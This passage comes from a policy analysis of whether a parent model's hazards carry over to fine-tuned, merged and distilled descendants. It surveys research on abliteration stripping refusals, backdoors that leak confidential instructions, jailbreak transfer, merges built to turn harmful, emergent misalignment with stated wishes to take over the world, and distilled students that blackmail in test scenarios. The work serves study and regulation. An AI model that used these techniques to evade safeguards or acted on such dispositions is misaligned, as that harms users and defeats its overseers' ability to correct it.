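| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Mean of 8 Llama models | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Mean of 4 Qwen models | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

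The spread within each family is much larger than the average change. A regulator who knew only that a model came from Llama-3.2-1B could not predict whether it had become safer or more dangerous. The labels don't help much either, since the version intended to remove refusals changed less than some ordinary fine-tunes. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer than its parent, but it also refuses far more harmless requests. The Llama mean slightly overstates the damage because it includes the original base model, which never had the parent's safety training. Without the base model, the average loss on harmful requests is about 3.1 points.

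A single test of one model can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training). Measured safety varied, often substantially, with the dataset, the number of passes through it and how randomly the model chose its words. It varied even between models whose training differed only in the random seed.

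Models that have lost their refusals sometimes regain them when fine-tuned again. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited refusals out of models and then fine-tuned them on a general dataset in which about one answer in a thousand was a refusal. This largely restored the behaviour without reversing the edit to the weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, did not restore it. A model fine-tuned from F may therefore be safer or less safe than F, and F's own results won't show which.

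### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Planted behaviours, or backdoors, fade under later training but often remain usable. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, and that an attacker can design one to last longer. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a behaviour that leaked a model's confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The trigger still caused the leak about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean parent, so its new owner would have had no reason to suspect anything.

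Accidental weaknesses carry over as well. Tan and colleagues searched eight chat models for prompts that got past their refusals, then tried those prompts on five fine-tunes of each model. Prompts found on a fine-tune's own parent generally worked better than prompts found on an unrelated model. With their strongest method, the average success rate ranged from 63% to 89% across the eight families. Largely the same kind of fine-tunes had refused nearly every plain request, so a regulator who tested F only with plain requests would have passed it.

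Shared ancestry explains only part of this result. Prompts from unrelated models also worked on many of the fine-tunes, often more than 60% of the time, which suggests that even unrelated language models share some weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) points to internal similarity as the cause. Among 380 pairs from 20 open models, no pair with highly similar activations had a low rate of jailbreak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. A fine-tune usually resembles its parent closely, so it is likely to share the parent's weaknesses, but an unrelated model may share them too.

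A fault can also survive an edit that removes a safeguard. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared two open models with their abliterated versions on statements about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored each model from −1 (the position of the People's Republic of China) to +1 (that of Taiwan's government). Abliteration changed the scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt by at most 0.06. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it removed every refusal about 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

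Testers can easily miss such a trait, as Ko's results for the unedited NVIDIA model show. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when asked in Simplified Chinese characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, but only 0.06 for the same question in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. NVIDIA had tested for unwanted bias only in English.

### Traces inside the network

Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with its parent's can reveal some effects of training that don't show up in conversation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with narrow training, for example on false facts or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its parent on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the parent's activations from the fine-tune's over the first five tokens, and averaged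 the differences. They then translated the average into the words it most resembled, and added it to the fine-tune's activations to exaggerate its effect. For the model trained on financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. A regulator who holds the weights of both P and F could therefore learn a good deal about F's training without seeing the training data.

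However, the method works because the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents mostly failed, and broad chat training left few or no traces. F's maker might remove the evidence just by following good training practice, so a negative result wouldn't show that F's training was harmless.

A related method searches for the topics on which training changed a model most. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a base model to reproduce the activations of its chat version on harmless text, then checks where the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, they differed more on political topics sensitive in China than on any other group of topics. These topics did not stand out for Llama 2, the control. If an authority used this method on P and found a suspicious topic, it would know to test F on that topic.

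A descendant can lose a behaviour but keep the structure behind it. Han and Takahashi measured how closely the refusal directions of parent and fine-tune aligned (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). The values ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the Qwen family. These values were poor predictors of the overall loss of safety and ability. Sushi-Coder's direction was almost the same as its parent's, although it had lost 13.5 points on harmful requests.

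The surviving structure can help make descendants safer. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety direction once from each parent and strengthened it in all the descendants with a small add-on to the weights. In the Llama family, this raised the score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the test prompts came from the same benchmarks as those used to find the direction, and nobody tried to defeat the add-on.

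Developers may also be able to make refusals more durable from the start. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that builds several refusal directions into a model. In three models, seven or eight of these directions were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones at the end of training. However, they had persisted only through later updates in the same safety training, which is a much easier test than fine-tuning by a third party.

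### When fine-tuning makes a descendant worse than its parent

Narrow training can also create a danger that P did not have. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that, in answer to unrelated questions, it also expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study's rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

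Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, which they asked to complete 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model with a second copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from the degradation that any fine-tuning causes. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the copy trained on secure code in the two runs, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three other models showed the effect in one run.

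Fine-tuning on insecure code produced emergent misalignment consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has produced it in models with 8 to 14 billion, so models below 200 billion can't be assumed safe with other data.

Misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

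In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned. An authority should therefore be wary if F's maker reports having fixed the problem with a little extra training.

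Emergent misalignment weakens the idea that a restriction on P should simply pass to F, since the hazard may begin with F. But P can apparently pass on a susceptibility to misalignment even when it behaves well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

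### Merged models

In a plain merge of P with another model Q, every weight is an average:

θ_M = αθ_P + (1 − α)θ_Q,

where θ stands for a model's weights and α is P's share. For M, α is 0.4. M's behaviour need not follow that proportion, because a network multiplies the effects of successive layers.

Suppose a signal passes through two layers, each of which multiplies it by one weight. P's weights are 2 and 2, so the signal comes out four times as strong. Q's are 0 and 0, so nothing comes out. With α = 0.4, both of M's weights are 0.8, and the signal comes out at 0.64 times its original strength, 16% of P's result. If Q's weights were also 2 and 2, M would multiply the signal by 4 whatever the value of α. If P had 2 and 0 while Q had 0 and 2, neither would pass any signal, but an equal merge would have 1 and 1 and pass it at full strength. Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments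 have found all three patterns.

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) took adapters that had made models broadly misaligned and merged each with either a harmless adapter or another misaligned one trained on a different kind of bad advice. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained. When both adapters were misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of the two parents' rates.

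| Share of the misaligned model (α) | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 80% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 70% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 60% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 40% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

When M made up 40% of the merge, nearly all of the misalignment remained or none did, depending on the partner, and results differed even among harmless partners. In these experiments, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned model's. When they instead merged at natural scale with a strongly aligning adapter, a 10% share of the adapter was enough to remove the misalignment. The merging method also mattered. At a 90% share, plain averaging kept 85% of the misalignment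 in Qwen, while a more selective method called TIES kept 48%.

The broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow harm the model had learned directly. With a 60% share, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Someone who tested the merge only with general questions might miss the remaining harm. All of these experiments merged adapters, so whole-model merges may behave somewhat differently.

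Merging can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its hazardous knowledge almost intact. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends chat models with their own base models, in shares from 10% to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base. That is reasonable for a public base model, but the argument doesn't help if the base is itself restricted.

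A merged model often keeps safeguards that both of its parents have. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten models, each merged from a different pair of five fine-tunes, still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. The merged models also inherited the weaknesses of their common base model, which fits the pattern for traits that both parents share.

Deliberately planted faults carry over less predictably. According to earlier work reviewed in *BadJudge* (2025), merging can suppress a model's backdoor when that model makes up about half of the result. But an attacker can prepare a model that behaves safely until someone merges it. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), which covered nine language models and four merging methods, merges of this kind gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time, although each model was safe on its own. An authority therefore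 can't establish that a merged model is safe by testing only its parents.

Some capabilities, by contrast, do not appear in a merged model even when its parents seem to have all the necessary skills. Zhou and Rodolà tested adapters that answer questions about another model's activations. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time at finding a secret word that another model was concealing. Adapters trained on one task each succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. Merging two models that each have part of a dangerous capability therefore won't necessarily produce the whole capability, though one example is weak grounds for relying on this.

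### What to presume about F and M

Before any tests, an authority can reasonably presume that F has P's dangerous knowledge, because F's maker used only 1% of P's compute and had no particular reason to remove that knowledge. Low scores for F on a test of hazardous knowledge would weaken the presumption, unless refusals could account for them. If F refuses to answer, it may still have the knowledge, and anyone who removed the refusals could then get it.

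The authority shouldn't presume that F has kept P's safeguards, because public fine-tunes vary too widely. It should run the same refusal tests on P and F, with several random seeds and in every language F's users are likely to speak. The tests should include harmless requests, so that a model that refuses almost everything doesn't pass as safe. Good results would justify treating that version of F as safeguarded, but not other versions of F or other fine-tunes of P.

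The authority should presume that F has any hidden faults already found in P. It can check by repeating on F the tests that exposed them. If F passes many varied attempts, the presumption about those faults weakens considerably. A planted behaviour is much harder to rule out when nobody knows its trigger. Access to the parent helps with this, because one recent backdoor detector relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

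To assess M, the authority first needs to find out where P's hazard came from, and testing the base that P and Q share would answer much of that question. If the base already has the dangerous knowledge or the fault, M very probably has it too, and the 40% share is irrelevant. If P's own post-training introduced the hazard, M may have kept almost all of it or almost none, and the authority needs to know whether Q has the same trait. If M's maker won't identify Q, the authority has no sound basis for presuming that merging diluted the hazard and has to rely on tests of M itself.

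## What students learn from a teacher's outputs

S, T and C took no weights from P, so anything they inherited from it came through text. A student can learn what the text shows, such as how to solve an equation. In experiments since 2025, students have also picked up traits of their teachers that have no apparent connection with the text, most reliably when student and teacher started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published their results in *Nature* in 2026.

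### The number-sequence experiments

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, by fine-tuning it or by adding a line to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher works on an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers, writing code or reasoning through mathematics problems.
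3. A filter removes answers that are badly formatted or refer to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This student never sees the line about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on answers from a model without the trait.

In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured owls, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. They also trained students on numbers from teachers that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. These students gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control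 students.

OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the models in those experiments, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on open models and added politicians, actors and chess moves. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and 10,000 of those that passed the filter were used for training. The effect was sometimes very large. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers when its teacher loved Trump, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and chess moves generally transmitted preferences less well than numbers. When the teacher's favorite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen students became less likely than the controls to name it.

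Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the trait, since a classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Qwen declined to name a favourite politician in 20% to 25% of cases before training on a politician-loving teacher's numbers, and less often afterwards. A student can therefore lose some of its reluctance to answer as a side effect of training on text that contains no politics.

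Other researchers have extended the result to more realistic tasks and more serious traits. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with lists of names and minerals, reasoning about everyday questions, and news summaries, though its strength varied. Through the summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student at close to 100%, while one for giraffes did not pass at all. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a skill, using unrelated data to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also transferred a backdoor. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing female names from the teacher's training set, and on none of those with male names or no names.

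A student may also pick up traits that are similar to its teacher's but not identical. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, across five models, that when a student picked up its teacher's preference for a city, animal or colour, its preference for similar ones tended to rise too. An auditor who tests the student only for the exact fault found in the teacher could miss part of what the student picked up.

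When teacher and student came from different base models, Cloud and colleagues mostly saw no transfer. A Qwen student trained on a GPT model's output showed almost no effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably started from the same checkpoint, were an exception. Outsiders seldom know which checkpoint a closed model started from, so they may not know whether a student shares its teacher's base.

### Why a shared starting point matters

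Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this pattern. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, written as one long list of numbers, and suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T. For the prompts in the student's training set, let J be the table of derivatives, which gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately

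JΔθ_T.

The student's training program measures the error as half the square of this difference and takes a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The student's weights change by

Δθ_S = η JᵀJΔθ_T,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results. This inner product is positive if the changes point broadly the same way:

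Δθ_T · Δθ_S = η (JΔθ_T) · (JΔθ_T) = η |JΔθ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait by taking a small training step to reduce some loss (a measure of error on the teacher's task), then to first order the student's loss on that task cannot rise. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) states the theorem in terms of this loss.

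A student model can pick up a teacher's preference by training on numbers the teacher generates, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose training the teacher to prefer owls changed its weights by 0.01 and 0.02, and the student still has the original weights. If the next number in a sequence depends on both weights, with derivatives 3 and 1, the teacher's output differs from the student's by 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.05. One training step of size 0.1 then changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.015 and 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.005. If the second weight also governs answers about animals, the student has moved a quarter of the way to the teacher's preference.

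The guarantee applies to the change as a whole, not to each weight or behaviour. If the second derivative were −1, the outputs would differ by 0.01, and the student's weights would change by 0.003 and −0.001. The inner product would still be positive (0.00003 − 0.00002), but the second weight would have moved away from the teacher's. A teacher trained on many things at once could therefore pass on some traits and the opposite of others. The inner product can also be zero or too small to matter.

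The theorem describes one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It also assumes the student imitates the teacher's full outputs. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer is expected when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, but is more puzzling when it sees only sampled tokens. In many of the experiments, the teacher is the original model with an extra line in its system prompt. Its weights have not changed, so Δθ_T is zero and the theorem does not directly apply.

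It also gives no guarantee for T. If a student starts from different weights, with a different table of derivatives K, its step is

η Kᵀ(JΔθ_T + d),

where d is the difference between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired the trait. This expression contains no square, and most of the step may go towards removing old differences that have nothing to do with the trait. If the models also have different layouts, their weights cannot even be compared one by one. None of this proves that transfer to T is impossible, only that it would need another explanation.

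### A direction in the activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offered an account that covers teachers with a system prompt. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They calculated the teacher's vector by running the original model with and without the instruction to love cats and averaging the difference in activations. They calculated the student's by comparing the fine-tuned student with the original model, both without the instruction.

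The two vectors came to point in much the same direction during training, while a control student's alignment stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it favour cats. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the numbers lost nearly all their effect on students, even though the instruction was still in the prompt.

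This account helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Steering Qwen with its vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made it favour those animals, and students did not learn to favour them either. It also suggests why the base model matters. Adding an owl vector makes a model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A filter removes the talk about owls but leaves the changes in the numbers. Those changes depend on the model's particular internals, so training on the numbers moves a student with the same internals toward the owl direction, but usually doesn't do so in another model.

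Dubiński's team found a case that a single vector does not fully explain, and Blank and colleagues do not claim that one vector explains everything. The best single vector the team could find for letter counting raised accuracy to 48.8%, while the strongest subliminal training reached 59.8%. An authority that holds the weights of P, S and their common base could look for a shared direction when the trait is a simple preference. If the trait is a skill or a backdoor, it would be unwise to clear S because no shared direction was found.

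### Where the accounts disagree

Researchers disagree most sharply about how the student has to be trained for subliminal learning to occur. Blank and colleagues found none when they updated all the student's weights instead of training a low-rank (LoRA) adapter, and none with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight. They concluded that the effect requires both low-rank training and an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. If they are right, a developer could avoid the problem by choosing another training method.

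Feng, Springer and colleagues show in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026) that the choice of training recipe mostly changes how much data the student needs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student trained with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible adapter, did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, every student they trained acquired the preference strongly, including the fully fine-tuned one. Plain gradient descent transferred the preference with 100,000 different examples but not with 10,000 repeated many times.

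The result is surprising because developers use small adapters and penalties on large weight changes to keep fine-tuning from altering a model too much. Feng and colleagues suggest that these limits favour simple explanations of the data, and that "this teacher loves cats" is a simpler explanation than thousands of memorised sequences. They caution that most of this work concerns simple preferences, and that more complex traits may need larger adapters. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and reproduced the earlier pattern before removing it, so I would put more weight on their experiments than on the earlier failures.

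Researchers also offer different explanations for why some students learn nothing. Blank and colleagues point to how weakly the model represents the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point to how the student is trained. Their Llama students hardly changed under the standard recipe, but began to show the teacher's preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into activations. The two explanations are compatible, since one is about differences between traits and the other about differences between recipes. Either way, if a developer trains one student on a dataset and finds nothing wrong, the dataset could still be unsafe for another student.

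The requirement of a shared base model also looks less strict now. Feng and colleagues got weak transfer between different base models through numbers alone, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between different small models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences can pass between model families fairly reliably when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary prompts.

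Researchers disagree about whether this last result is the same phenomenon. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and language models could often identify. On that view, the student learned from hints in the meaning of the words, and a better filter might remove them. Draganov and colleagues had similarly suggested that different models learn common associations from their pre-training data. For a regulator, this means that using a different base model makes transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

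### Finding a trait nobody has named

If a regulator knows what is wrong with P, it can test S for the same fault. Two methods from autumn 2026 address the harder case, where the regulator doesn't know what to look for.

Hu and colleagues try to recover a teacher's hidden system prompt from training data the teacher produced. In theory, no other prompt predicts the teacher's answers better than the one that produced them, so an investigator can search for the prompt that predicts them best. Their method, SALVE, first puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the system prompt would go and tunes them to predict the answers, without changing the model's weights. It then prompts the model to state its system prompt in words and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

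Given number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An older method that also asks the model for words succeeded in 17, and methods that searched for the text directly succeeded in none. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had left students unchanged, and from preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) selected using one model and read by another. However, the recovered prompts can include invented details. One correctly described a flattering assistant but also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. False alarms seem to be rare, since SALVE almost always returned generic prompts when Hu and colleagues ran it on randomly chosen preference data. But researchers had deliberately built in every hidden effect SALVE was tested on, so it is unclear how well it would find one that arose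 by accident.

Egan and colleagues have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, and train a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait that the teacher passes on regardless of the task should change the weights similarly each time, whereas the changes from learning useful skills should vary from task to task. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the direction in which the weight changes are most consistent. In the simplest case, it divides the average change along each direction by the variance of the changes along that direction.

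For example, suppose three datasets change the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but its variance is 10.7, against 0.0067 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives scores of about 0.56 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

The researchers used nine tasks to find the direction, then subtracted it from a student trained on a tenth task. At a suitable strength, this removed the animal preference while the student still did its task well. Subtracting much more made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could identify the trait without guessing it first. A regulator that can query P and has the common base could in principle find a direction the same way, then check S along it. But the method always returns some direction, which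 may represent a skill. The researchers tested only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion weights, and the method's main assumption may not hold for backdoors, which show only under particular conditions.

### What ordinary distillation passes on

Developers usually collect answers to a wide range of prompts rather than random numbers, remove the answers they don't want, and train a model that may come from a different family than the teacher. Two informal studies from 2026 used a similar process, and both found that unwanted behaviour passed to the student.

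Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to 10,000 prompts from the training set of the open model Olmo 3. It then tested the students for blackmail, in a highly contrived scenario, and for refusing to believe that the year was 2026. Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both behaviours, while those trained on the original Olmo data showed neither. With Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers, the students' scores also broadly followed their teachers'. Since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initializations, the team counts the transfer between them as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause.

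The students were less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so a student can be worse than the model it learned from. Their tendency to express distress when repeatedly told they were wrong hardly depended on the teacher.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the work with open models from different families. Gemma 4 31B taught Nemotron 3 Super, and Qwen3.5-9B taught Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma blackmailed in nearly every run of the test scenario, and Qwen denied documented facts about topics censored in China roughly 44% of the time. The table gives the students' rates of the unwanted behaviour.

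| Student's training | Blackmail (Nemotron) | Denial of facts about China (Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None from this teacher | 4.7% | About 1% |
| Teacher's answers to 20,000 general prompts | 25.8% | Over 30% |
| The same, with related examples deleted | 26.2% | About 35% |
| A better-behaved model's answers on related prompts | 8.7% | About 5% |

Deleting related examples did not help. For blackmail, Conmy deleted the 4% of prompts that involved role-play. For China, there was almost nothing to delete, because only 4 of the 20,000 answers touched on sensitive topics. Supplying better answers was much more effective in both cases, although for China this meant adding 660 new prompts on the subject. Google DeepMind found the same contrast with blackmail and dates. These results suggest that a regulator should give little weight to a claim by S's maker that it filtered P's outputs carefully.

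Some attempts at transfer failed. Blackmail did not pass from Gemma to a Qwen base model (0% to 1%) or to Llama-3.2-3B (at most about 3%), although the Llama model was probably too weak to follow the scenario. Both studies are informal, and neither shows what in the text causes the transfer.

Filtering may itself leave a recognisable trace in the data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the unsafe agents' records and almost none of the normal model's. The unsafe agents' remaining plans averaged 9 to 14 words, against 65 or 66 for the normal model, and a simple classifier based on word counts separated the two sets perfectly. Yet the unsafe agents' remaining actions were, if anything, the less consequential ones, so a student that copied only the visible choices would have become more cautious.

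### Do capabilities transfer while safeguards do not?

Anthropic argues that illicit distillation gives a student the teacher's dangerous capabilities without its protections. Students do gain skills that the collected text demonstrates, which is why developers distil models. They can also pick up a teacher's way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a 32-billion-parameter model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing software, and finds that the student used the teacher's full range of actions. But this resemblance explained little of the student's success, since its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%.

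The usual evidence that safeguards don't reliably carry over to students comes from a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. If DeepSeek distilled American models, as OpenAI and the US government allege, the safeguards evidently did not carry over in working order.

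But the evaluation can't show that distillation was the reason, because it compares finished products that differ in their base models, their data and the effort their developers put into safety. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse such requests after any distillation, and may have decided not to put much effort into it. Chinese developers do train refusals when they want them. The center's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found the model heavily censored in Chinese, though much less so in English, and that behaviour is unlikely to have come from an American teacher. A regulator can therefore infer something about a developer's priorities from a model's weak resistance to malicious requests, but rather little about the effects of distillation.

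A controlled test would train the same student on the same prompts twice, once with answers from a teacher with strong safeguards and once with answers from a teacher without safeguards, and measure refusals before any further safety training. The closest experiments have had mixed results. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a planted backdoor that made them refuse whenever a trigger appeared. The teachers did so almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on their output probabilities sometimes inherited considerably more. An ordinary safeguard is broader than a response to one trigger, so it may pass to students more easily. Google DeepMind found that students of teachers that seldom blackmailed also blackmailed less, which suggests that good conduct can be inherited too.

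Safeguards probably go missing because of the data the student's developer collects. A million solved equations contain many examples of algebra and hardly any refusals. A developer who wanted P's refusals could send P dangerous requests and train on the replies, at little extra cost, while one who wants a maximally compliant product will delete any refusals from the data. Distillation lets the developer choose whether to teach the safeguards, though leaving them out is easier, whereas editing a refusal direction out of the weights strips them from a model that already has them.

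### What to presume about S, T and C

S shares P's base, and hidden traits pass most reliably between models with the same base. An authority that has found a dangerous disposition in P should therefore presume that S may have it, and require S's maker to test for it even if the 200,000 outputs look harmless. It should also ask how the maker trained S. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, far fewer examples were enough when training a small adapter, but full fine-tuning showed no effect at 25,800 examples and a strong one at 500,000, so it is uncertain whether 200,000 would be enough for full fine-tuning. The presumption should be weaker than for F, because subliminal transfer varies so much between traits and models. For dangerous knowledge, the shared base is the better guide, because if the base already has the knowledge, S very probably does too, whatever P's text contained.

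T's maker trained it on a million of P's reasoning traces on mathematics, starting from a base model in another family. The authority can presume that T acquired some of P's mathematical skill and style, but not its knowledge of virology, which T would have had to get from its base model or other data. Dispositions are harder to judge. They have passed between families, but mostly through broad prompts, and mathematics gives a teacher's dispositions less room to appear. If P is found to blackmail or deceive, the authority has good reason to test T for the same behaviour, but little reason to restrict T before testing it.

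Neither S nor T should get credit for P's safeguards. Their makers should have to show that each model refuses what it should, just as if they had never used P.

The authority has almost no basis for extending P's restrictions to C. C's maker started from random weights, so the theorem gives no reason to expect C to inherit P's hidden traits. In most of the experiments, researchers fine-tuned models that were already trained, using data that came largely or entirely from one teacher, whereas 98% of C's corpus came from sources other than P. If P's 200 billion tokens include working instructions for something dangerous, C may have learned them, as it would from any other text. This possibility is a reason to search the corpus for such instructions and test C for what they teach, as it would be if a person had written them.

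## Independent source and inevitable discovery: would the model exist without its parent?

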